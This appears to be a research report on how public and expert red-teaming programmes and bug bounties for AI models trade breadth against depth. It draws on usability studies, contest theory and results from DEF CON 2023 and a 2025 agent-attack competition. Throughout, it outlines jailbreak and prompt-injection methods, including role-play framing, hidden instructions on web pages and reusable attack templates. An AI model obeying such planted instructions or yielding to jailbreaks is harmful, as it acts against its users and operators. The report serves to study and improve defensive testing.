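# Breadth of participation and depth of feedback in communities that test and criticise AI systems

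## Who criticises AI systems from outside, and what do breadth and depth mean?

Companies that build AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, test them before release, and the larger companies also let outsiders look for flaws. These outsiders include security researchers, biologists, students, election officials, online pieceworkers and hobbyists. Some work for weeks under contract, while others spend less than an hour at a public event. Organisers must decide how many people to let in and how much time, information and access to give each of them.

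The work is usually called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that someone can fix the flaw. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union against a blue team playing the United States. Computer security later adopted it for exercises that imitate an attacker. With AI, the attack can be as mild as an ordinary question. At a public event in 2023, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India, and the model gave a general answer that contained nothing specific to the town. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, treat this as a real finding because the internet has little information about such places, so a model trained on it can only invent an answer or respond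 that it does not know.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A trivial example is getting a chatbot to swear against its rules by asking it for the lines of a foul-mouthed pirate in a play. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which depend on the particular question, from universal ones, which work across many. The pirate trick would be universal if it worked for nearly any blocked request.

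In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in the material a model reads to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a recipe page might carry a hidden line telling any AI assistant to recommend pickles. When a user asks the assistant to summarise the recipe, the summary ends by praising pickles. Singh and colleagues mention a worldwide contest in which entrants had to make models output "I have been PWNED", hacker slang for a defeat.

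A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. The person who found the pickle trick would send in the steps, staff would repeat them, and the company would pay if the trick worked again and mattered. Both conditions exclude many reports. When OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems in its products, it required prompt injections to work at least half the time and ruled out jailbreaks that only produce rude language. Staff must therefore sort incoming reports into valid, duplicate and worthless ones, a process called triage.

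### Three admission rules

In an open programme, anyone may take part or submit a report without prior screening. The best-known early example is the Generative AI Red Team event held in August 2023 at DEF CON, the largest annual computer-security conference. Gray Swan's Arena, a website that hosts public contests to break AI models, is also open. In an application-based programme, people apply and the organiser screens them, as Anthropic does for its bounty. In an invitation-only programme, the organiser chooses who takes part. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an invitation-only arrangement in which the company picks specialist organisations to assess models before release.

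| Admission rule and programme | Who may join | What they may test | Pay | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open: red-team event at DEF CON (2023) | People attending the conference | Language models from eight developers, for 21 listed kinds of flaw | Points in a scored contest | The event produced an open dataset of conversations that drew out harmful content |
| Application-based: Anthropic's model safety bounty (2026) | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Whether a universal jailbreak gets past the company's filters on a set of harmful biology questions | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic gives permission |
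| Invitation-only: OpenAI's outside assessments (2025 terms) | Organisations and experts whom OpenAI chooses | Early versions of models, in some cases with fewer safeguards | Offered to all assessors, never dependent on the result | Work that OpenAI has reviewed and approved |

Newer arrangements go further than the bottom row. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR employee-level access and, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

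The labels that companies give their programmes are an unreliable guide to who can take part. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) calls a bounty "invite-only" and in the same passage tells readers how to apply for an invitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited a vetted list of biology testers and also reviewed new applicants. Its successor, which OpenAI (2026) announced in July, is "private" but has a public application form. OpenAI calls its bounty for safety problems "public", yet researchers "apply" to it. A safer guide is whether anybody screens the testers before they start, and whether the testers or the organiser made first contact.

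Many people test AI systems without asking the company for permission, so none of these rules cover them. They have black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals, training or safeguards. Singh and colleagues note that United States law does not protect even good-faith testing of this kind, and that a company may suspend the tester's account or sue for breach of its terms of service. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who test in good faith and within stated rules.

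People choose to take part in open programmes, so the participants are not a representative sample of the public. They had to hear about the event, be able to get to it and have the time to spare. Singh and colleagues list registration fees, skills, outreach and awareness among the barriers, and a community college student at the DEF CON event told them that many people from the student's community did not know it existed. People who enjoy breaking software will also break it more often than ordinary users do. Their success is usually measured by the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, though studies differ on whether an attempt is one message, one conversation or a whole session. Under any of these definitions, the rate measures how often those testers succeed when they are trying to cause a failure, not how often the model fails someone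 who wants help with a letter.

### Measuring breadth and depth

Breadth is how many people take part and how much they differ in skill, language and background. The obvious measures are the numbers of participants, working languages and professions. Depth is how useful and well evidenced each person's findings are, and how hard they were to find. It depends on skill, time and access. Its measures are less straightforward: hours per person, the severity of the findings, whether others can reproduce them, and the share of reports that prove valid.

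A large number of participants can make a programme look broader than it is. Anthropic's early red teaming, in 2022, relied on crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks online. Singh and colleagues describe how some of them wrote a single template, asking for an insulting term for X that starts with Y, and changed the values by hand to finish more tasks. A hundred such attacks add almost nothing to the search for flaws. Organisers want breadth for its coverage, the share of a system's flaws, or kinds of flaw, that the group finds between them. Nobody knows the full list of flaws, so coverage is hard to measure directly, and organisers count people and prompts instead.

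The measures of depth also have problems. Hours measure the effort put in, and a skilled tester may need few of them. Reproducibility is the clearest of the four measures, because a rule like OpenAI's 50% threshold sets the same test for everyone. Severity depends on who is judging. Feffer and colleagues distinguish risks whose definition and danger people agree on, such as a model leaking private information, from risks they disagree on, such as hate speech or violent images, where judgements depend on context and values. Two panels could reasonably grade a finding of the second kind quite differently.

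A more practical problem is that outsiders can seldom see the share of valid reports. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that OpenAI does not show which reports it has accepted or why. The share also depends on the programme's rules. A programme that declares most jailbreaks out of scope will reject more reports than one that includes them, even if both receive the same reports.

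The distinction between breadth and depth of participation is older than AI testing. John Farrington and Anthony Bebbington (1993) drew it in development studies, and Andrea Cornwall (2008) took it up. Participation is deep but narrow if a project involves a handful of villagers at every stage, from naming the problem to making the decisions, and wide but shallow if it informs and consults a whole district. Cornwall thought that participation both deep and wide was an ideal that often proved unworkable, and that organisers should look for the balance that suits their purpose.

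Depth in that literature means a share in decisions, whereas in this report it means the quality of findings, and testing can have one without the other. Most outside testing of AI is shallow by the development writers' standard, however good the testers are. Singh and colleagues point out that public events let people evaluate systems that companies have already built but don't let them shape the ones under development. Even skilled consultants under contract rarely heard what the company had done about the problems they found.

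### Why the two compete

Breadth and depth draw on the same budget. Suppose that each of *n* participants costs *a* to recruit, screen and set up, earns *w* an hour for *h* hours, and sends in *r* reports that each take *t* worth of staff time to sort. The programme then costs

*n* × (*a* + *wh* + *rt*).

As an invented example, suppose each participant costs $100 to set up, $50 an hour, and $25 of staff time for each of two reports. A budget of $100,000 then pays for 500 people for one hour each, or 46 people for forty hours each. With the total fixed, increasing the hours per person (*h*) reduces the number of people (*n*) the organiser can pay for. A larger budget can increase both. With $200,000, the organiser could have 60 people for sixty hours each, which is more people and more time per person than 46 people for forty hours.

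Contests and bounties pay only for success, so an organiser can attract a large crowd and get weeks of work from the keenest few without paying for their time in advance. But someone still has to read every report, including the bad ones, and the people able to judge a subtle report are usually the company's own safety staff, who have other work.

The most sensitive testing tends to involve few people, even at companies that could afford to pay thousands of testers, because each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. Some tests need a model without its safeguards, or questions whose answers would help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI gives some outside assessors models without safeguards, under strict security measures. Findings can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse.

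### How practice looked in 2023 and 2024

Two studies describe how companies and civic groups ran these exercises in the early years of public chatbots. Both are dated, since they predate most of the standing bounties for jailbreaks, but they show that there was little agreement on what red teaming involved.

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. In five of the exercises, companies tested their own models (Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude). The sixth was the DEF CON event. Some exercises addressed a specific question about national security, while others searched generally for "harmful" behaviour. The testers were hand-picked experts, crowds or other language models. Crowds used an ordinary interface and spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Experts had looser limits and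 sometimes a model without safeguards, and two of the companies red teamed for six or seven months before release.

Those conditions showed in the results. Crowds under time pressure went where harmful outputs were easy to produce and could leave harder areas untouched, while experts explored fewer things in more detail. Because the experts had more skill, more time and better access, the comparison can't show which of the three made their testing more detailed. Feffer and colleagues noticed that none of the six cases tried the obvious combination of a crowd with open-ended instructions and generous resources.

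Reporting varied just as much. Only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and only one of those released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave its complete cost, so it is impossible to work out how cost-effective either kind of team was. Every exercise found problems, including some that more systematic tests had apparently missed, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had made red teaming a central part of AI policy. Feffer and colleagues responded that treating such a loosely defined practice as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". They chose their cases from public reports, and companies may well have done more than they disclosed.

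Singh and colleagues published their interview study in 2025 as a joint project of Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events: the DEF CON event, a session where election officials and other experts tested chatbots' answers about elections, and a community event in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They recruited interviewees through the two organisations' own networks, and the Alliance had helped to host the DEF CON event, so the study is better evidence of what people in the field argued about than of how many held each view.

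One of those arguments was about how much instruction to give testers. An organiser of a public competition preferred to impose little structure, hoping that people would report harms the organisers had not thought of. A tester inside a company valued a list of known risks but had seen colleagues rely on it and keep reproducing the categories they were given. This makes breadth harder to measure by counting participants, because a large and varied crowd working from a list of 21 flaws may search more narrowly than a small group without a list.

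Interviewees disagreed more sharply about who should do the testing. Singh and colleagues sort the relevant knowledge into three kinds: how AI systems work, how a field such as medicine works, and what a particular community finds harmful. An expert on AI risk management complained that companies were recruiting people "off the street" with no training in testing, and asked why anybody should trust their results. An auditor of algorithms took nearly the opposite view. She argued that attackers on a computer network are specialists, but anyone can use a chatbot, so specialists like herself are a poor guide to what its users will do with it. The risk manager was probably worried about flaws that take training to find, and the auditor about flaws that untrained users will soon run into. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2024 post in which Anthropic found that community events tend to identify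 general types of harm rather than clearly describe high-risk threats, but come closest to the conditions of public use.

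## When does adding reviewers help more than choosing better ones?

Whether adding reviewers helps more than choosing better ones depends on how the organiser uses their contributions. Suppose a company asks 50 people to test a chatbot that gives tax advice. To fix as many flaws as possible, it puts all their findings on one list and deletes the duplicates. To learn how badly the chatbot can fail, it needs only the worst flaw on the list. To decide how serious that flaw is, it might ask all 50 people to rate it out of ten and take the average. A careless reviewer can't remove anything from the list or make the worst flaw less bad, and mainly wastes the time of staff who have to reject bad reports. But when the company averages ratings, that reviewer's counts as much as anyone else's.

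### Pooling everyone's findings

Take one flaw, and suppose that each reviewer has the same probability *p* of finding it and works without any contact with the others. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *p*. Two reviewers both miss it with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

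1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 51% with two reviewers and 83% with five. Each new reviewer adds less than the last, because others have already reported a growing share of the flaws they find.

Much of the evidence for this formula comes from usability research, the study of what makes software confusing or slow to use. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, ran four experiments in which evaluators looked over a design and commented on it. Individual evaluators found only 20 to 51% of the problems, which is why the method pools several people's lists. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to 11 studies of users and evaluators, and it fit nearly all of them closely. The value of *p* averaged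 0.31 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.58.

That average led to the rule of thumb that five users find 85% of a product's problems, since 1 − 0.69⁵ is about 0.84. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* notes that the rule holds only for problems that affect at least 31% of users. If a problem affects one user in a hundred, the chance that at least one of five users will run into it is about 5%. Many of the failures that worry AI companies are rarer than that.

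The formula can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody has found. If one reviewer finds 10 flaws on average and a pair finds 17 between them, then *p* is 2 − 17/10, or 0.3, and the total number of flaws is 10/0.3, or about 33. Nielsen and Landauer found that such estimates vary considerably with four reviewers and stabilise at about six. In one of their studies, 15 users of an office suite found 145 problems, 76 of which came up with only one user each, and the model's estimate of the true total was about 166. The overlap between reports is also useful in red teaming. If most reports are duplicates, more people of the same kind will probably add little, but if most flaws have only one finder, it's worth continuing. However, the estimate covers only the flaws that this kind of reviewer can find.

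### What skill adds

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) compared reviewers at three levels of skill. They all read the same printed exchange, in which a bank customer tries to move $1,000 between two accounts by pressing telephone keys and learns only after entering everything that they have no access to this function. The exchange contained 16 known problems. Computer science students with no usability training found 22% of them on average, usability specialists found 41%, and specialists who also knew telephone systems found 60%.

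| Reviewers | Found by one person, on average | Found by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Students without usability training | 22% | 51% by five people, over 75% by fourteen |
| Usability specialists | 41% | 74% by three people, 87% by five |
| Usability specialists who knew telephone systems | 60% | 81% by two people, 90% by three |

Fourteen students therefore did about as well as three specialists, but that ratio didn't hold for individual problems. Most people in every group noticed that the error message came too late. But only 3% of the students and 11% of the usability specialists noticed that a telephone menu should name each option before giving its number, so that callers needn't memorise numbers they may not want, compared with 71% of the specialists who also knew telephone systems. General usability expertise hardly helped with this problem because the order matters much less on a screen.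 None of the 31 students spotted that the system used both "press" and "enter" for the same action. Nielsen himself missed six of the 16 problems and added them after reading other people's lists.

An organiser who uses a single average rate in the formula will expect too much from extra people. In these results, with *p* at 0.22, the formula predicts that five students will find 71% of the problems, but they found 51%. The 22% is an average over a few problems that most students saw and many that hardly any did, so five students often report the same obvious ones. Applying the formula to each problem with its own rate gives 49%, close to the actual figure.

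Whether it helps more to add reviewers or to choose better ones can depend heavily on the flaw, as three invented cases show. The first is an easy flaw, which might be a chatbot that ignores its rules when the user writes in capital letters. The second is a hard flaw, which might be a jailbreak that needs several unusual steps in the right order. The third might be an insult in a language that only 1% of participants speak, where each speaker has a 50% chance of finding it.

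| Flaw | Open group and its chance of finding the flaw | Ten experts and their chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 novices, *p* = 0.02: 0.87 | *p* = 0.2: 0.89 |
| Hard | 100 novices, *p* = 0.0001: 0.01 | *p* = 0.05: 0.40 |
| Only 1% of people can recognise it, each with *p* = 0.5 | 100 people: 0.39; 1,000 people: 0.99 | Experts from outside that 1%: 0 |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *p*, so doubling the number of reviewers helps about as much as doubling each one's chance of success. In the easy case, *np* is 2 for both groups, and they perform nearly equally well. It takes about 11 novices to match one expert there. In the hard case it takes about 513, so an organiser would need more than 5,000 novices to match the ten experts, and few organisers could recruit that many.

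In the language case, a participant picked at random has a 1% chance of speaking the language and then a 50% chance of finding the insult, so *p* is 0.005. Adding experts who don't speak it won't help. But an organiser who knew which language mattered could invite two speakers and have a 75% chance of finding the flaw. Opening the programme to 1,000 people is a good policy mainly when the organiser doesn't know whom to invite. The same is true of skill, since a few participants tend to account for most of the successes in large competitions, and an open programme is partly a way to find them.

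### New people or more hours

An organiser could also give the same people more time. If every hour of work had the same independent chance of finding a flaw, it would not matter whether ten people worked for one hour or one person worked for ten. A budget that could pay for either 500 people for an hour each or 46 people for forty hours each should then go to the 46, who would work 1,840 hours in total.

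One reviewer's hours aren't independent of each other, because people repeat themselves. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked participants to estimate how many asterisks they had been shown on a screen. Averaging several guesses from the same untrained person improved accuracy. After a dozen practice rounds with feedback, people guessed much better, but each person's guesses were so alike that averaging them no longer helped, while averaging across different people still did. Estimating asterisks is very different from finding a chatbot's flaws, but a skilled tester who keeps returning to the same few tricks would have the same problem.

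Bug bounties offer closer evidence. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), by Thomas Maillart and colleagues, takes its title from the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that if enough people look at a piece of software, any bug will be obvious to somebody. Maillart and colleagues found that the more bugs a researcher had already reported to a bounty programme, the less likely that researcher was to find another one there. They concluded that managers should keep bringing in new people, who look at the software differently, rather than rely on a loyal core. Some of the decline is probably because the easy bugs have already been found, which makes the search harder for newcomers too. The decline may be smaller for AI products than for ordinary software, since each new model can bring new flaws for experienced testers to find.

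### Looking for the worst flaw

When the goal is to find the most severe problem, the number of reviewers and the variation among them can matter more than their average skill. Suppose that each person's best finding gets a severity score, and that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected top score is about 65 among ten people, 75 among 100 and 82 among 1,000. Ten experts with an average of 60 and the same spread would also reach about 75, matching the crowd of 100. But if the crowd's standard deviation were 15, its expected top score would be about 88, well above the experts', even though its average would still be 10 points lower.

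This calculation leaves out effort, and people may not try as hard against 999 rivals as against nine. In a standard model from contest theory, entrants compete for a single prize worth *V*, and each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Each entrant then does best by putting in effort worth *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², where *n* is the number of entrants. For a $10,000 prize, that is $2,500 each with two entrants, $900 with ten and $99 with 100. Results like this led many economists to advise against open entry, and in some models the ideal number of contestants is two.

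In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (2008), Terwiesch and Xu argued that each contestant tries less hard as others join, but that the organiser may still gain from having more attempts to choose from. A later paper, *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, corrects mistakes in their theory and shows that some of the most skilled contestants may try harder when there are more contestants, because they expect to face a better runner-up. This matters for red teaming because the most skilled people are the most likely to find the worst flaw.

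*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses unusually good data on this question. TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions, divided entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who had 75 minutes to solve three problems. People in different rooms worked on the same problems, but some rooms had fewer competitors, largely because people signed up and didn't appear. This let the researchers compare 9,661 contests over 645 problems, adjusting for the skill of the people in each room.

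Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical level of 283. Strong performances declined more than weak ones. But the top score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The extra chance of an outstanding entry roughly made up for the loss of effort.

The effect of adding competitors depended on the type of problem. TopCoder's staff labelled each problem by the areas of knowledge it drew on. An extra competitor lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on problems from a single area, but raised it by about 2.2 on problems that combined several. One problem was to work out how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table. It needed only simple mathematics, and 82% of the submissions were correct. Another, about the chances of scoring in a basketball game, combined geometry, mathematics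 and graph theory (the mathematics of networks), and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that organisers should reserve open entry for problems where nobody can tell in advance which approach will work.

Looking for a universal jailbreak in a new set of safeguards seems closer to the basketball problem, and trying a familiar prompt injection on another product seems closer to the playing cards. If so, open entry suits the jailbreak search better. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers inferred effort from the scores, and nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, while a red-teaming contest may have thousands of entrants and last for weeks. Many bounties also pay for every new flaw, not just the best one, which makes rivals less discouraging, although a researcher still loses out if someone else reports the same flaw first.

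### Averaging ratings

Red-teaming organisers need averages when a panel grades how severe a finding is or whether an output is harmful at all. Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the median of nearly 800 guesses at the weight of an ox at a country fair was only nine pounds out. But errors cancel only to the extent that people make different ones. If each judge's error has variance *σ*² and any two judges' errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is

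*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. Suppose that judges rating severity out of ten have a typical error of 2 points, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Averaging the ratings of five such judges reduces the typical error to about 1.26, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 1.01. Five better judges, with individual errors of 1.5 points and the same correlation, reach 0.95. No number of the original judges could match that, because their average error would never fall below 1.

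In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) analysed nearly 1,400 people's laboratory estimates of things like distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. For each question, they ranked the judges by past accuracy and compared three policies: following the top-ranked judge, averaging the top few, and averaging everybody. Compared with the average judge's error, averaging everybody cut the error by 37% in the laboratory data and 21% among the economists. Following the top-ranked judge cut it by at most 25% and 15%, while averaging between two and ten of the top-ranked judges cut it by up to 42% and 26%. The small groups' advantage over the whole crowd was statistically clear among the economists but could have been chance in the laboratory data.

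The finished article, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), extended the work to 90 data sets and recommended groups of five knowledgeable judges. Such a group leaves out the worst judges without relying on the organiser to pick the single best one, which is hard. Mannes and colleagues mention an economist who was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in one half-year, then ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation in the next. When they let students choose between a single economist's forecast and the average of 11, the students chose a single economist 80% of the time and usually did worse as a result. An organiser who builds a severity panel from last month's contest winners may be making the same mistake.

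An organiser with a longer record of reviewers' past judgements can choose among them more precisely. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen measured how much each of 1,233 forecasters had improved or worsened the group's predictions of almost 200 events. They dropped the forecasters who had made the predictions worse and weighted the rest, which gave more accurate predictions than a plain average. Such a record would be hard to build for red teamers, because there is seldom a correct answer against which to check their severity ratings of AI flaws.

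A plain average also cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes an audience of about 5,000 people who guessed the number of Roman emperors. The answer was 134 and the average guess was 19.5, probably because people counted only the famous ones they could remember. Stafford says somebody in the room must have been close, but the other guesses outweighed theirs. Pooling the guesses without averaging them would have kept the close one, but only someone able to check it could have picked it out. Jailbreaks are easy to check because staff can run one again and see whether it works.

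### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known case for variety over skill in 2004. In their computer simulation, problem solvers searched a ring of 2,000 random numbers for the highest one. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12, for example 2, 5 and 11. It checked the numbers that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher one, and stopped when none of its steps reached a higher number. In a team, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, until none of them could find a higher number. Hong and Page ranked the solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with ten picked at random. On average, the random team reached higher numbers. The best solvers had similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places.

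A theorem shows that a random team of problem solvers will almost certainly outperform a team of the top individuals if the teams come from a large enough pool and two other conditions hold. No single solver can always find the best answer, and whenever one gets stuck short of it, some other solver must be able to make progress.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is trivial and that people had drawn large social conclusions from it. In a huge pool, the team of top solvers is made up of copies of the single best one, so it gets no further than that solver would alone. The random team wins because of the set-up, since it is large enough to contain the people who, by assumption, can always make progress. Thompson also thought that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which is useful in many kinds of search, rather than those of diversity.

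Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the random teams won because their members had different step sizes, and that the random draw was only how they came to differ. In the same year Patrick Grim and colleagues changed the ring and found that the result depended on how random its numbers were. When neighbouring numbers resembled each other, being good at the search was a more general skill, and a team of the best solvers could win. Thompson seems right that the theorem adds little to its assumptions. The simulation still supports the modest claim that individually excellent people may share a blind spot, which a ranking of individuals won't reveal.

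Simulations can't show whether red teaming resembles the random ring or the smoother one; that takes evidence from real red teaming. If the people who break one model are usually the people who break the next, skill is general and organisers should pick the best performers. Some evidence from industrial research points the other way. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Jeppesen and Lakhani of InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems. Solvers were more likely to succeed the further a problem lay from their own field. But companies presumably post problems that their own specialists have failed to solve, so a fresh approach helps more there than it would on an ordinary problem.

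Hong and Page also assumed cooperation. Crooked Timber's *Collective Wisdom* (2011) notes that Page assumes groups can easily combine what their members see, which leaves out the ways real groups mislead themselves. In a bounty, a tester who is halfway to a jailbreak also has little reason to share it with a rival, who might finish it and take the money.

### When reviewers think alike

The detection formula holds only if reviewers succeed or fail independently, which they don't when they share a method. Suppose 100 people all learn to jailbreak models from the same online guide. There is a 30% chance that the guide's methods can expose a certain flaw at all, and if they can, each person has a 20% chance of finding it. Each person's overall chance is therefore 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. Using that figure, the formula gives a 99.8% chance that at least one of them finds the flaw. The group's real chance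 can't exceed 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the guide's methods can't expose the flaw, however many people use them. Adding one person who hasn't read the guide could therefore improve the group's chance more than adding a thousand who have.

Experts can also duplicate each other's findings. Ten biosecurity specialists with the same training may find few more problems than three would, and the same applies to contest entrants who all try last year's winning trick. Nielsen and Landauer found slight signs of overlap even among people who had worked separately, and thought a small correlation between the problems different people found would explain them. The correlation is likely to be stronger among people who read the same forums.

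Copying does further damage because it also affects people who started with different ideas. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes an experiment in which crowds that could see the current consensus did worse than crowds that could not see other people's answers. A live leaderboard or a busy chat channel may have a similar effect on a red-teaming contest. Once someone posts a prompt that works, changing a few words, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did with their template, is easier than looking for something new.

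Sharing can still help. A jailbreak that takes six steps may be beyond any one tester, but testers who share their partial successes could succeed together, as the solvers on Hong and Page's ring did. A sensible compromise is to have people search alone at first and then let them see each other's findings. Usability evaluators already inspect a design separately before anyone combines their lists. Contests with a single prize make sharing difficult, since nobody wants to help a rival win, but an organiser could pay everyone whose work went into the final attack.

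## What have large open competitions found?

The organisers of several large public contests have published figures on how many people took part, how many attacks they tried and how many worked. These figures can be used to check some of the theory about crowds. The contests count attempts differently, so their success rates are rarely comparable.

### DEF CON 2023

At the DEF CON conference in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models over two and a half days. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and graders accepted 2,702, or about 1.2 per person. The slides also give an average of 3.82 conversations per user, although the totals imply 7.8. The lower average may count people who queued again for another session as new users.

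Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. One task was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and another was to make it insist that an invented mountain range was real. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, compared with 414 for a task on harmful behaviour in languages other than English and 191 for one on inconsistent treatment of minority and majority groups. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds short of time pick easy targets, though the credit card task may also have sounded more fun.

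Short sessions made it hard for anyone to dominate. The three winners had 21, 19 and 18 accepted submissions, together about 2% of the total. Results were much more uneven in later contests, where people could work for weeks.

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped to organise the event, published a transparency report, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary. The most successful strategies, such as asking the model to play a role or write a story, were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Claiming authority on a topic could also get the model to agree with something false. According to the report, innocent users might do the same by accident and get the answer they wanted to hear rather than a correct one.

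The event was much less useful for comparing models, because the dataset doesn't label conversations by company and the companies supplied quite different things. Some provided research models with little safety training, while others provided systems with extra layers of protection. According to the report, collecting data on this scale also helps to find systemic harms rather than unlikely ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, argued in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that public events bring in more varied perspectives than a typical professional red team. The published totals don't show who found what, so they can't be used to test that claim.

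The 2024 event was more open-ended and had fewer participants. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers looked for flaws in a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme paid participants who showed that OLMo's documentation needed to disclose more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards.

### The 2025 agent competition

By 2025, organisers had turned to AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email, a web browser or a shop's ordering system. In March 2025, a month after Anthropic had let the public attack a demonstration of its filters, Gray Swan opened a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios,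 and that over 62,000 of the attacks succeeded. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an AI medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

The organisers hid the models' names and released new scenarios each week. An AI system judged the attacks first, and human experts ruled on appeals. Prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, excluding staff and computing costs. Some prizes went to the people with the most successes and others to the fastest. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, the contest's rules, also offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to break a model and fast-tracked job interviews to the ten highest scorers. The organisers therefore used one event both to attract beginners and to find experts.

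Every model failed repeatedly in every type of scenario. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper also reports a success rate of 12.7%, which is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Indirect prompt injections, which are attacks hidden in material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

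Every model failed in every scenario, so more participants could not have increased the number of scenarios in which a model failed. They could only have caused the same failures in new ways or sooner.

The researchers then tested whether attacks that had worked on one model transferred to the others. Between 15% and 50% did, according to Andy Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models transferred best, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks also worked across scenarios with hardly any changes. One, a template with a blank for the harmful request, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on one of Google's models and 33% on models from two other companies.

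Zou and colleagues reduced the 62,000 successful attacks to a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that they could run on other models. They filtered the attacks with a stricter AI judge, then kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, which left 4,700. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, they could have kept at most 4,840, so at least 85% of the combinations must have supplied all five. They then ran the benchmark on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario caused failures in 20 to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario caused failures in nearly all of them for most models.

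The sampling rule gives every combination roughly equal weight, however many people attacked it. This corrects for participants' tendency to attack the same targets, but it also discards information about which attacks were easy to find.

### A contest with known solutions

In September 2025, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and Hack The Box, a training site for hackers, held a ten-day contest of 11 tasks. Unlike the agent competition, it used puzzles that the organisers had built to be solvable, so it measured participants' skill rather than a product's flaws. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the first task, and about 34% solved the last, which required getting past an agent's access rules and extracting private performance reviews.

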